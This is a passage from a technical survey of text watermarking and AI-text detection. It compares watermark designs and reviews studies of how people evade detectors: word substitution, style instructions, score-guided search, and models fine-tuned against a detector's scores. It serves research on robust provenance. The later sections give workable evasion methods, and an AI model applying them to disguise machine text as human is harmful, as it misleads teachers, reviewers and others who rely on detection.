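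PMark also gives an upper limit on the chance that a paraphrase destroys the evidence in one channel. If the paraphrase has a cosine of 1 − d with the original, the limit is the probability that an ordinary sentence scores within √(2d) of the median. This guarantee is weak even for close paraphrases. At a cosine of 0.95, √(2d) is about 0.32, while a sentence's cosine with a random vector in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04. Nearly every sentence therefore scores within 0.32 of the median, and the limit is close to 1.

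The detector also needs the medians, which the full version gets by having the model generate a new set of candidates for each sentence tested. A version that needs less computation assumes that every median is zero. This is roughly true because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to most embeddings, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

PMark's secret bits depend on a sentence's position in the text, not on the sentence before it, so rewording one sentence does not affect how the detector checks the next. But if a rewriter merges the first two sentences, every later sentence moves up one place, and the detector compares it with the wrong bits.

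Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMARK*, measured the damage on 500 samples each of book summaries and web text from C4. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite each whole text without reusing its words or phrases. The table shows the share detected at a false positive rate of 1%. The Mistral model has 24 billion parameters and the Nemotron model has 9 billion.

| Watermark | Mistral, books | Nemotron, books | Mistral, C4 | Nemotron, C4 |
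|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 34.4% | 45.6% | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| SemStamp | 39.8% | 34.5% | 17.2% | 27.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 43.1% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| PMark | 57.5% | 28.3% | 48.9% | 28.3% |

PMark was the best of these four with Mistral but the worst on Nemotron's book summaries. The two studies share a lead author, so careless reimplementation probably doesn't explain the difference. The sentence-level watermarks had no consistent advantage over the green list, although they were designed to resist paraphrasing. UPV, another word-level watermark, was detected in 48.8% and 53.2% of Nemotron's texts, more than any of the four.

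### SAMark: one region for the whole answer

Huo and colleagues' design, SAMark, depends on neither the previous sentence nor the position. For each answer, the server randomly picks one side of each of two secret vectors, and every sentence in that answer must lie on the chosen sides. The sentences can then appear in any order.

The server draws 64 candidates for each sentence and discards those on the wrong side of either vector. It scores the rest by adding up tanh(30 × cosine) over the two vectors, which favours sentences well away from the border. This function rises steeply near zero and then levels off. A cosine of 0.01 scores 0.29 and a cosine of 0.04 scores 0.83, so borderline sentences score much lower, but extreme ones gain little extra. In a separate test on book summaries, using this function during generation raised detection after the rewriting attack from 67.4% to 93.2%.

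The detector has no record of which sides the server chose, so it estimates them from the text. For each vector, it adds up the cosines of all sentences and uses the sign of the total as its estimate of the chosen side. It then computes the same tanh scores relative to those sides and divides their average by its standard error. Because the detector picks whichever side fits the text better, unwatermarked text also gets a positive score on average. The result is therefore not a standard z-score, and the threshold has to be set from tests on unwatermarked text.

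In the rewriting test, SAMark caught 88.1% and 90.2% of the book summaries and 76.8% and 72.9% of the C4 texts. These are large improvements in every column of the table, but SAMark's developers reported them.

Forcing every sentence into one region can make the text repetitive. Without countermeasures, 29% of four-word sequences in the output were repeats. SAMark reduces this share to 5% by filtering out candidates too close to earlier sentences in wording or meaning and giving a bonus for new vocabulary. The evidence on quality is mixed. On Mistral's C4 texts, GPT-4.1-mini rated SAMark's version better than the unwatermarked one in 82% of pairs. But when it ranked the output of all methods together, SAMark's text came slightly below the unwatermarked text.

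The approach still takes a lot of computation. Huo and colleagues report that SAMark sampled 47 tokens for every token of output, compared with 50 for PMark and about 65 for both SemStamp and k-SemStamp. SAMark's detector used only the encoder, whereas PMark's had to generate more than 1,000 tokens for each sentence it checked.

### SemField: one score for the sum of all sentences

SemField does away with regions. The key generates a vector ω whose components are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The detector converts each sentence into an embedding of length 1, adds the embeddings up to get a vector A, and computes

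Z = ω·A / ‖A‖

where ‖A‖ is the length of A. For any fixed text that does not depend on the key, Z has a standard normal distribution over the random choice of key, so the p-value follows directly. Dividing by the length also prevents repetition from inflating the score. If a text repeats one sentence ten times, both ω·A and ‖A‖ grow tenfold, and Z stays the same.

The server generates 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that gives the text so far the highest Z. In a variant called SemField-PL, the first sentence may point along ω or against it, and later sentences reinforce that direction, so the detector ignores the sign of Z and doubles the p-value.

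Shuffling whole sentences does not change Z, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This assumes that the sentence boundaries stay in place. Merging two sentences replaces their two embeddings with one new embedding, which can change the score.

For insertions and deletions, Gumma and colleagues prove a limit on the change. If an edit changes A by Δ and the result is A′, then

|Z′ − Z| ≤ 2‖ω‖‖Δ‖ / min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

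In a typical case with 768 dimensions, ω has a length of about 28. Deleting one sentence from a 20-sentence text gives a Δ of length 1, and A′ has a length of at most 19, so the bound on the change in Z is at least 2.9. The average watermarked text from OPT-1.3B scored only about 1.8 above its threshold. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that such a text would still be detected after losing one sentence.

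In practice, the score is much more stable than that. After Gumma and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of the sentences, SemField still detected 72% to 81% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, depending on the model, while SAMark detected 21% to 23%. When human sentences made up 80% of the document, SemField detected 37% to 53%, SemField-PL 21% to 29%, and SAMark almost none.

The same test exposed a fault in SimMark, a 2025 watermark that relies on the similarity between neighbouring sentences. Its detection rate rose to nearly 100% as human sentences diluted the watermarked text, but mixing unrelated sentences into human documents also raised their average score from 0.22 to 12.39. The detector was reacting to the mixing, so a threshold set on ordinary documents would have flagged nearly any human document mixed this way.

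Gumma and colleagues also rewrote whole documents with DIPPER and with Qwen3.8-27B, which they told to avoid the original words and phrases. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for 500 news-like texts generated by OPT-1.3B. AliMark turns each sentence into a short binary code, and k-SWordStamp, the design by Diaa and colleagues, marks units smaller than a sentence.

| Watermark | Unaltered | DIPPER | Qwen3.8-27B |
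|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.8% | 35.0% | 4.2% |
| SemStamp | 99.6% | 38.0% | 13.2% |
| k-SemStamp | 92.6% | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| SimMark | 89.4% | 55.8% | 30.2% |
| PMark | 99.4% | 48.6% | 13.6% |
| AliMark | 99.4% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| k-SWordStamp | 96.0% | 73.6% | 49.6% |
| SAMark | 90.2% | 72.8% | 67.2% |
| SemField | 97.4% | 88.8% | 69.4% |
| SemField-PL | 99.8% | 82.6% | 69.2% |

Watermarks that do not depend on sentence order did best against the chat model. SemField's lead over SAMark in the last column is small, and the threshold depends on only about five of the 500 human texts. When Gumma and colleagues set thresholds on 10,000 human texts instead, SAMark's rate after the Qwen rewrite fell to 46.6%, while SemField-PL's rose slightly to 71.8%. They kept the rival methods' original settings but ran the whole comparison themselves, and they describe SemField as a proof of concept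 rather than the best method overall.

A false positive rate of 1% is also far more lenient than the rates in the Three Bricks tests. After the Qwen rewrite, OPT-1.3B's texts had an average Z of 3.1 with SemField, but a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 4.3. Longer texts would help less than with a word-level watermark, because sentences on the same topic point in similar directions, which makes ‖A‖ grow almost as fast as ω·A. If the average cosine between sentences were 0.3 and each contributed equally to the signal, going from 10 sentences to 20 would raise Z by about 5%, whereas doubling the length raises a green list's expected score by 41%.

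Because SemField relies on the overall direction of a text, its false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same subjects, and perhaps on the same people. By the paper's formula for two sentences, which applies equally to whole documents, the scores of two fixed texts have a correlation equal to the cosine between their directions. If a human essay scores 2.6 and the same student writes another whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the first, the second essay's expected score is about 2.3. The false positive rate averaged over many documents would not reveal this pattern.

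The method needs many candidates per sentence. In a smaller test with Llama-3.2-1B, the average detection rate on unaltered and rewritten text was 4% with two candidates, 90% with 64 and 95% with 128. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made the candidates more varied and raised detection after the Qwen rewrite from 66% to 92%, but perplexity rose from 6.9 to 34.7, which suggests the text was much less natural.

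### Green lists that depend on meaning

Word-level watermarks don't require the model to write dozens of sentences for each one it keeps. An ordinary green list changes completely when one of the preceding tokens changes, even if the new word is a synonym. SIR, which appeared in 2023, instead computes its list from the meaning of the preceding text. An auxiliary language model turns that text into an embedding, and a small trained network turns the embedding into values that are added to the logits. The training makes similar contexts produce similar values, so rewording the earlier text changes the list only a little. Replacing the marked word itself can still remove its signal, because a word and its synonym may receive unrelated values.

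Whether SIR outperforms sentence-level watermarks depends on the test. When GPT-3.5 rewrote 200-token news texts one sentence at a time, Hou and colleagues' k-SemStamp remained detectable in 55.5% of them and SIR in 24.7%. In the whole-document test on OPT-1.3B, SIR remained detectable in 25.0% of texts after the Qwen rewrite and k-SemStamp in 3.4%. In Hou and colleagues' test on book summaries, SIR's output was also less natural than unwatermarked text, with a perplexity of 20.3 compared with 11.9.

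Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026), in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, added the meaning of the candidate word to the calculation. Their method, DEW, embeds the last three tokens with a multilingual encoder and looks up each of the 32 most likely next tokens in the language model's own embedding table. Secret random matrices project both kinds of embedding into a common space. DEW then raises or lowers each token's logit according to the cosine between the token's projection and the context's. Synonyms have similar embeddings, so their logits change by similar amounts, and replacing one with another preserves some of the watermark signal.

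Schäfer and colleagues generated 200-token texts with Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase or translate them. The detection rates below are for a nominal false positive rate of 1%, with DEW at the stronger of its two settings. The last column gives the average time to generate one text, which was 3.8 seconds without a watermark.

| Watermark | Paraphrased | Into German | Into French | Seconds |
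|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| k-SemStamp | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 56.8 |
| SIR | 63.1% | 21.1% | 18.0% | 7.2 |
| DEW | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | 4.8 |

k-SemStamp took about twelve times as long as DEW and caught fewer than half as many paraphrases. Even so, 2.1% of its sentences reached the limit of 100 tries and may not carry the mark. The timings come from a public toolkit, so an optimised service might be faster.

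DEW's advantage is in translation, where its multilingual encoder gives related meanings similar embeddings across languages. SIR did better after paraphrasing. Schäfer and colleagues set the thresholds using unwatermarked English text from the same model, which they did not paraphrase or translate. The actual false positive rate for paraphrases or German text may therefore differ from 1%. The stronger DEW setting also lowered quality somewhat. In paired comparisons, GPT-4o-mini judged the unwatermarked text better more often than the watermarked text, by a margin equal to 11% of all pairs.

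*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) assigns every token in the vocabulary to one of four clusters of related meanings. At each step, the server adds up the model's probabilities within each cluster. It then chooses a cluster using the key and the clusters of the preceding tokens, and draws a token from that cluster according to the model's probabilities. To limit false alarms, the method caps the probability that any cluster can carry the mark, and some positions carry no mark. The model's original probabilities remain unchanged when averaged over the random draws. The detector estimates the probabilities with a smaller model, repeats the draws and counts how often the observed token is in the expected cluster.

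In PASA, replacing a word with another from the same cluster changes neither that word's score nor the random draws that follow it. In Ai and He's test on news-like text, DIPPER changed about 60% of the words. At a false positive rate of 1%, PASA detected 59.0% of the paraphrased texts without reordering and 53.8% with strong reordering, while the green list's rate fell from 47.5% to 31.0%. The paper's text gives slightly different rates for PASA, between 55.8% and 58.8%, which are also higher than the green list's. The comparison covers only word-level methods. Generating 300 tokens took 13.35 seconds with PASA and 12.93 seconds without a watermark.

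Such coarse clusters probably weaken the watermark's secrecy. With four clusters and a context of three tokens, only 64 histories are possible, so the same few random draws recur constantly. A wider context would allow more histories but, as with the green list, weaken resistance to edits. When Ai and He replaced half the words, widening the context from three tokens to eight lowered detection from 72% to 15%.

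*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) brings meaning-based lists to open models, whose users could switch off any watermark that the server adds. It changes the weights of the model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into logits. One matrix maps that state into a space where similar meanings lie close together, another selects from a fixed set of green lists, and a third adds the corresponding amounts to the logits. The product of the three matrices becomes part of the published weights, so generation needs no extra model or candidates.

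An instruction-tuned model then paraphrased 200-token texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 90.7% of the paraphrased texts from Llama-2-7B and 79.1% of those from Mistral-7B. The figures for SIR were 75.3% and 76.3%. Some of the advantage comes from a stronger detector, which compares the probability of the text under the watermarked and original models. The clearest evidence that meaning helps is that, with the same detector, a version without the matrix that brings similar meanings together caught only 76.2% and 73.2%.

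A developer using OpenStamp must keep the model's original weights private, because anyone with both the original and watermarked weights could subtract one from the other and recover the watermark. OpenStamp therefore cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. Its detector must also run the model on every text it checks, and its score has no general p-value because the typical score for human writing varies with the source.

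### When there are few ways to say something

All these methods need several acceptable continuations to choose from. Translation offers few, so SemStamp suffers from region collapse there. Le and colleagues argue that clustering, which k-SemStamp uses, makes the problem worse. In their test on single German sentences, k-SemStamp detected 33.0% of the watermarked translations, compared with 73.7% for SemStamp.

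SeqMark, the remedy that Le and colleagues propose, magnifies the small differences between good outputs. The server first samples about 50 likely translations and averages their embeddings. It then subtracts this average from each candidate's embedding and uses random planes to assign the result to a region. Subtracting the average removes what the translations share, so two that differ mainly in tone or word order can end up with embeddings that point in very different directions. Across the translations, the average cosine similarity between outputs fell from 0.97 to 0.01.

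SeqMark detected 77.3% of the watermarked single-sentence translations, and 76.9% of the texts it flagged were watermarked. If the test contained equal numbers of watermarked and human texts, the false positive rate was about 23%, compared with about 50% for SemStamp. Both rates would be too high for a detection to count as evidence about a single sentence. With paragraphs of eight to ten sentences, SeqMark detected every watermarked translation at a false positive rate of 1%, while SemStamp detected 30% and the green-list watermark 11%. The translations scored about as well as unwatermarked ones on an automatic quality measure.

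To recompute the average, the detector needs the original prompt and must generate the same samples again. Le and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the average from the prompt. This removed the need for sampling but lowered detection of single sentences from 85% to 75% in a separate test.

They also acknowledge that SeqMark may be vulnerable to paraphrasing. Their preliminary attack often produced poor paraphrases, so it doesn't show how well SeqMark would withstand a good paraphraser. There is reason for concern, because at a cosine similarity of 0.01, two good translations are about as likely to fall on opposite sides of a random plane as on the same side. This lets the server find a valid translation among many similar ones, but it also gives someone who replaces the marked translation with another good one the same chance of moving it out of its region. SemStamp resists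 paraphrasing because it treats such similar sentences as the same, which also leaves it little room to mark a translation.

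## Language models used to evade detectors: the study by Shi and colleagues

The paraphrasers in the experiments so far do not watermark their output. If every strong language model did, or had a classifier trained on its output, attackers would find it harder to get a rewrite that detectors miss. In 2023, Shi and colleagues tested whether detectors would then withstand attacks. They call a model protected when a detector recognises its normal output with high accuracy. Their attacker may use only a helper model protected by the same detector.

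### Why a protected helper makes evasion harder

Because a paraphraser writes every word of the new version, that version is still detectable if the detector also recognises the paraphraser's writing.

For watermarks, this protection depends on how strong the helper's own mark is. In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-13B write texts of up to 128 tokens with a green-list watermark (δ = 2). The detector found this watermark in 99.9% of the texts. The same model then paraphrased them, either without a watermark or with a second green-list watermark under a different key. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

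| Paraphraser's watermark | Original watermark detected | Paraphraser's watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Weak (δ = 2) | 52.8% | 19.8% |
| Strong (δ = 5) | 4.1% | 97.4% |

With the weak second watermark, the two detectors together flagged at most 72.6% of the texts, barely more than the first detector flagged alone when the paraphrase had no watermark. The strong second watermark made nearly every paraphrase detectable, but detecting it identifies the paraphraser rather than the model that wrote the original. The strong watermark also raised the perplexity of the paraphrases from 7.0 to 15.7.

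Paraphrasing affects other detectors in different ways. When Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase its own answers, the share that OpenAI's classifier caught fell by half, although the classifier was meant to recognise ChatGPT's writing. But *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) notes that plain paraphrasing can make text easier to detect with Fast-DetectGPT, the successor to DetectGPT. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) reports the same effect for RADAR, a trained classifier.

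Protected helpers were largely hypothetical in 2023. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and that several other major providers would do the same. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* followed in October. These companies presumably use different keys, so this is closer to Luo and colleagues' experiment than to a single detector for all models. Attackers can also still run an unwatermarked open model on their own computers.

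### Word substitution and style instructions

In the first attack, the helper suggests only single-word replacements that fit the context, and the attacker swaps some of them into the original. For a text of m words and a detector score f, the attacker looks for the version Y′ with the lowest f(Y′). Each word in Y′ must be either the original or one of the helper's suggestions, and at most 0.2m words may change.

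The helper's watermark doesn't carry over to the finished text, because a word's colour depends on the tokens before it. A watermarked helper may suggest "researchers" because the word is green at that point in its list of suggestions. In the finished text, the word follows different tokens, so its colour is picked again at random. The attack would work less well against Unigram, which uses the same green list whatever tokens come before.

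The attack has two versions. The first uses the detector's numerical score to search for the most effective combination of substitutes. The second works without access to the detector. It replaces random words when attacking DetectGPT and classifiers, but when attacking the watermark it replaces the tokens with the highest entropy, as estimated by a smaller model.

High-entropy tokens carry most of the watermark signal. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, a token chosen from thousands of equally likely options is green 82% of the time, while a substitute chosen without regard to colour is green 50% of the time. Each swap therefore removes 0.32 green tokens on average, and up to as much again at the next position, whose green list depends on the replaced word. Twenty swaps in a 100-token text could lower z by about 2.5. A word the model was almost certain to write is green only half the time, so replacing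 it doesn't reduce the expected number of green tokens at that position.

The second attack changes the request rather than the output, adding an instruction to imitate the style of a sample passage. Shi and colleagues searched for the instruction and passage that minimised the share of flagged answers on a small set of training examples from a dataset, then used that pair for every test input from the same dataset. The attacker needs access to the detector only during the search. The new answer can differ in content from the original, as long as it is a plausible response.

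Shi and colleagues tried style instructions only against OpenAI's classifier. A classifier learns how a model usually writes, so an unusual style can mislead it. There is less reason to expect this to work on a watermark, since the server favours green tokens whatever the style of the text.

### Results for watermarks

Shi and colleagues used 100 examples from each of two datasets, XSum and ELI5. For XSum, the model continued a news article from its first sentence, and for ELI5 it wrote a long answer to a question. They tested watermarks on GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-65B, with a watermarked LLaMA-65B as the helper, and scored only the first 100 tokens of each text. The detection rates below are for a false positive rate of 1%. The substitution attack did not query the detector. DIPPER changed about 20% of the wording and reordered the text.

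| Model and dataset | δ | Unattacked | DIPPER | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, XSum | 1.0 | 81% | 38% | 34% |
| GPT-2-XL, ELI5 | 1.0 | 72% | 34% | 33% |
| GPT-2-XL, XSum | 1.5 | 96% | 72% | 35% |
| GPT-2-XL, ELI5 | 1.5 | 91% | 67% | 47% |
| LLaMA-65B, XSum | 1.0 | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| LLaMA-65B, ELI5 | 1.0 | 70% | 45% | 34% |
| LLaMA-65B, XSum | 1.5 | 63% | 27% | 16% |
| LLaMA-65B, ELI5 | 1.5 | 95% | 72% | 61% |

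Substitution did at least as well as DIPPER in every row and did not use an unprotected paraphraser. The widest gap in detection rates, 72% against 35%, probably overstates the difference. The AUROCs in that row are 0.941 and 0.916, which would give detection rates of about 45% and 35% if all scores were normally distributed with the same spread. The threshold came from the 100 human texts for the same prompts, so a 1% false positive rate means one wrongly flagged text. A slightly different sample could have moved the threshold and changed the gap.

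The watermark was also weaker than in other studies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used γ = 0.25 and δ = 2 in their reliability study. In the ideal case of thousands of equally likely tokens, 100 tokens at γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5 carry as much evidence as 36 tokens at γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. If δ is 1 instead of 1.5, they carry as much as 19. Shi and colleagues kept δ low because a stronger watermark might harm the writing, which is a real constraint. However, some of the low rates in the table were already low before the attack.

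Longer texts would be easier to detect. If the detector's score grows with the square root of the length, the attack that left 35% of GPT-2-XL's 100-token news texts detectable would leave about 94% detectable at 400 tokens. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 36% of the 400-token texts would be detectable.

OpenAI's results for textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, suggest that this extrapolation is too optimistic for current models. In 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, adds that OpenAI's target false positive rate was 1%. GPT-2-XL's watermark reached 96% with only 100 tokens, so textGrain has much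 less signal per token than the supposedly faint watermark of the 2023 study. One likely reason is that newer models leave less choice for each token.

Synonym replacement has since become a routine test of watermarks. *WeaveMark* (2026) applied it to schemes that hide a 12-bit message in 200 tokens. WeaveMark did better than a rival scheme, RSBH, when synonyms replaced 10% or 20% of the words, but at 30% it recovered only 19.7% of the messages, compared with 25.9% for RSBH. The paper attributes the reversal partly to RSBH's narrower context (h = 1 instead of 2) and partly to its stronger bias, which lowers text quality. *SAEMark* (2025) reports that its AUROC stays relatively high even when synonyms replace half the tokens, but AUROC shows little about detection at strict thresholds.

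### Results for DetectGPT

On news texts generated by GPT-2-XL, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.259 when Shi and colleagues substituted words at random, and to 0.039 when they used the detector's scores to guide the search. Paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered it only to 0.352. Across both datasets and all three models, word substitution lowered the AUROC to between 0.12 and 0.31 without querying the detector, and to between 0.04 and 0.19 with queries.

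An AUROC of 0.039 means that the detector nearly always scores the attacked text as more human than real human text. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores would therefore catch most of these texts. An attacker who sees the scores could avoid this by stopping the attack on each text once its score reached the normal human range.

However, DetectGPT performed poorly on the stronger models even before the attack. Its AUROC was 0.56 on XSum and 0.55 on ELI5 for ChatGPT, and about 0.6 on both for LLaMA-65B. Shi and colleagues don't report detection rates because these were usually below 10% even for unattacked text. By their own definition, DetectGPT didn't protect these models. One reason for its poor performance may be that they took the probabilities from GPT-Neo instead of the model that wrote the text.

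In *RAFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) later ran score-guided substitution against a much better detector, Fast-DetectGPT. They used 200 news texts by GPT-3.5 and replaced at most 10% of the words. The attack lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.231, while DIPPER lowered it only to 0.961. Likelihood-based detectors can therefore fail against this attack even when they perform well on unaltered text.

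Wang and colleagues also showed that an attacker may not need the detector's scores. Their own method, RAFT, replaces the words to which another language model assigns the highest probability. On the same news texts, choosing words by this ranking, without the detector's scores, lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC to 0.003. When they used neither the ranking nor the scores, the AUROC was 0.751. This fits how such detectors work, since the replacements remove the most probable words.

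Fast-DetectGPT has largely replaced DetectGPT in newer comparisons, but its accuracy depends heavily on the test. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports AUROCs on XSum texts from 0.55 to 0.82 for one group of models and from 0.92 to almost 1 for another.

### Results for trained classifiers

Shi and colleagues tested OpenAI's AI Text Classifier on answers written by ChatGPT. They counted an answer as detected if the classifier scored it 0.9 or higher.

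| Attack | XSum: AUROC | XSum: detected | ELI5: AUROC | ELI5: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.888 | 30% | 0.871 | 54% |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | 0.800 | 14% | 0.762 | 27% |
| Substitution without queries | 0.699 | 2% | 0.590 | 2% |
| Substitution guided by scores | 0.434 | 0% | 0.315 | 0% |
| Style instruction | 0.549 | 5% | 0.667 | 21% |

The style instruction lowered detection more than paraphrasing did on both datasets. Substitution lowered it further, but the attacker has to query the helper for every text. The study does not give the share of human texts that scored above 0.9, so its detection rates can't be compared with those measured at a 1% false positive rate.

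The classifier was inaccurate even without attempts to evade it. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that it caught 26% of machine texts in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The page also warns that people can edit text to evade the classifier. Shi and colleagues ran their tests in early July 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its low accuracy.

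An older OpenAI classifier, trained on GPT-2's output, was harder to evade. Of the GPT-2 texts it had identified correctly, it misclassified 4% after paraphrasing with DIPPER, 2% after substitution without queries, and 68% after substitution guided by its scores. A classifier trained on one model's output can thus withstand changes made without its scores, but it remains vulnerable if an attacker can see them.

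Commercial classifiers have improved a great deal since then. In *MELD* (2026), Grammarly's detector caught 98.2% of machine texts and GPTZero caught 92.9%, at a false positive rate of 1% across settings that included attacks. Without attacks, they caught 99.7% and 95.7%. These averages are a poor guide to how well a detector would withstand an attacker who searches for its specific weaknesses.

A classifier can fail on unfamiliar text even without an attack. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on mathematical writing by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which were new at the time. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages as fully or partly machine-written. SnapJudge's own text detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs at a very strict threshold. It caught 65% after retraining with text from the two new models, which made up about 1.5% of its training data.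 An attacker who uses style instructions exploits the same weakness deliberately, so retraining on the resulting text might help until the attacker finds another style.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) also found a gap between classifiers and likelihood-based detectors. It ran machine-generated peer reviews through a rewriter meant to make them look human. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which are likelihood-based, then classified every review as human, while GPTZero, a classifier, still labelled 86.7% of them as machine-written.

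### What substitution does to the text

Shi and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate the first 20 test texts per dataset for fluency and for plausibility as a response to the prompt, on a scale from 1 to 3. For the watermarked news texts, substitution lowered average fluency from 2.65 to 2.45 and left plausibility at 2.68. With 60 ratings per method, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.2. The score-guided attack on DetectGPT reduced quality more clearly, lowering fluency from 2.79 to 2.35 and plausibility from 2.76 to 2.40.

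A sample in the paper looks worse than these ratings suggest. The watermarked LLaMA-65B's original text describes research on breast cancer that spreads to the bone. After substitution, the text contains the phrases "usually is not can be treated", about the disease, and "cancer cancer cells", about what researchers study. It also describes bone as the most common place for bone cancer to spread to. This last error changes the meaning, but the workers did not have to check the facts against the original.

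Shi and colleagues reply that spammers don't need perfect prose, only text that is hard to detect. That is reasonable for spam, where the sender loses little if some readers notice. A student who hands in the sample would attract suspicion even without a detector. The style instruction suits such users better, because ChatGPT writes the whole answer. With the instruction, its answers scored 2.67 and 2.73 for fluency on the two datasets, close to the 2.79 and 2.78 for unattacked answers.

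Later work confirms that substitution lowers text quality but suggests that attackers can limit the loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests on news texts, score-guided substitution raised perplexity from 8.5 to 28.1, compared with 11.4 for DIPPER. One of their samples reads "the crescent earth's natural satellite and star" instead of the crescent moon and star. The RAFT attack accepts a substitute only if it is the same part of speech as the original word. This rule lowered the perplexity of RAFT's output from 28.3 to 17.5 and left the attack almost as effective.

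The RAFT paper concludes from a survey that readers can't tell RAFT's output from human writing, but its figures don't support this. Readers preferred the human text in 185 of 396 responses, had no preference in 182, and never preferred RAFT's version. The paper excluded the other 29 responses, in which readers rated both texts as poor. The statistical test compares the 185 with the 182, which does not show that the two kinds of text are equally good.

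### Which detector held up best, and possible defences

Shi and colleagues conclude that watermarks were more robust than the other two kinds of detector. After substitution without queries, the watermark's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.92, compared with 0.59 and 0.70 for OpenAI's classifier and at most 0.31 for DetectGPT. They suggest that a statistical test is harder to mislead than detectors that rely heavily on neural networks.

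However, Shi and colleagues did not test the watermark against the score-guided attack, which did the most damage to the other detectors. In an experiment by Sadasivan and colleagues, choosing the lowest-scoring of five paraphrases cut detection to 4%, which suggests that a watermark would also do badly against an attacker who can see its scores. Shi and colleagues' finding therefore supports watermarks with a private detector more than those with a public one.

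Shi and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that combines the watermark test with the model's probabilities. Substitution has to turn many green tokens into red ones, and the new red words tend to be less probable than those the model would have chosen, so a detector could check whether a text's red tokens are unusually improbable. The rise in perplexity in Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that crude substitutions would leave such a trace, while RAFT's smaller rise would be harder to spot. Ordinary human editing also puts improbable words into a model's text, so the check could at most show that someone had changed the text, not whether they did so to evade detection.

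Another option is to train detectors on attacked text. Wang and colleagues tried this with Raidar, which uses a language model to rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. Training on RAFT's output raised Raidar's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.73 on attacked news texts but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.75 on unattacked ones.

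## Rewriters trained or guided to evade detection

The word-substitution attacks used by Shi and colleagues and the RAFT study must search each text anew for words to replace, and they often produce clumsy sentences. An attacker can instead train the model that writes or rewrites the text to evade detection in advance, or let a detector guide the model's choice of words. Such attackers are adaptive because they shape the attack using a detector's scores or their knowledge of how a watermark works.

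### Training on a detector's scores

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, used a simple form of this attack. Their attacker runs an open model and can obtain a detector's scores but knows nothing else about the detector. The model writes two texts for each prompt, and the detector's scores determine which looks more human. Training on many such pairs makes texts like the preferred ones more likely. In effect, it maximises

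average human-likeness score − β × divergence from the original model

where the second term keeps the model from drifting into nonsense. The attacker needs the detector only while collecting the pairs. Afterwards, the model writes text that is hard to detect without any paraphrasing.

The first target was RoBERTa-large, a classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. Training Llama-2-7B against it lowered the detector's AUROC on Llama's text from 0.84 to 0.63 and made Llama only slightly worse at predicting human text (its perplexity rose from 8.7 to 9.0). A much smaller β lowered the AUROC to 0.28, but GPT-4 then judged the trained model's text more fluent than the original model's in only 41% of comparisons. With the same small β, a model trained against the commercial detector GPTZero wrote gibberish.

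Nicks and colleagues also trained a small chat model to write stories that would evade Originality, the most robust of the commercial detectors they had tried. At a false positive rate of 1%, Originality flagged 89% of the stories before training, 32% after one round and 23% after two. The first round of training took two hours, and 10,000 scores from a commercial detector typically cost less than $150. The training data needn't match the intended use. Training on answers to general instructions lowered RoBERTa-large's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.43.

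Later studies repeated the approach with other models and detectors. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), a short training run on about 7,000 samples reduced detectors' performance by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text. *AuthorMist* (2025) trained paraphrasers against one commercial detector at a time and reports that they evaded their target detectors at least 92% of the time. That rate includes texts that the detector would have missed without any attack.

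### Paraphrasers that evade several detectors

*Adversarial Paraphrasing* needs no training. A chat model, Llama-3-8B, paraphrases the text one token at a time. At each step, the attack tries each of the most likely next tokens, scores each resulting partial paraphrase with a freely available detector, and keeps the token that makes the text look most human. The attacker runs this detector privately and never queries the detector that will judge the result.

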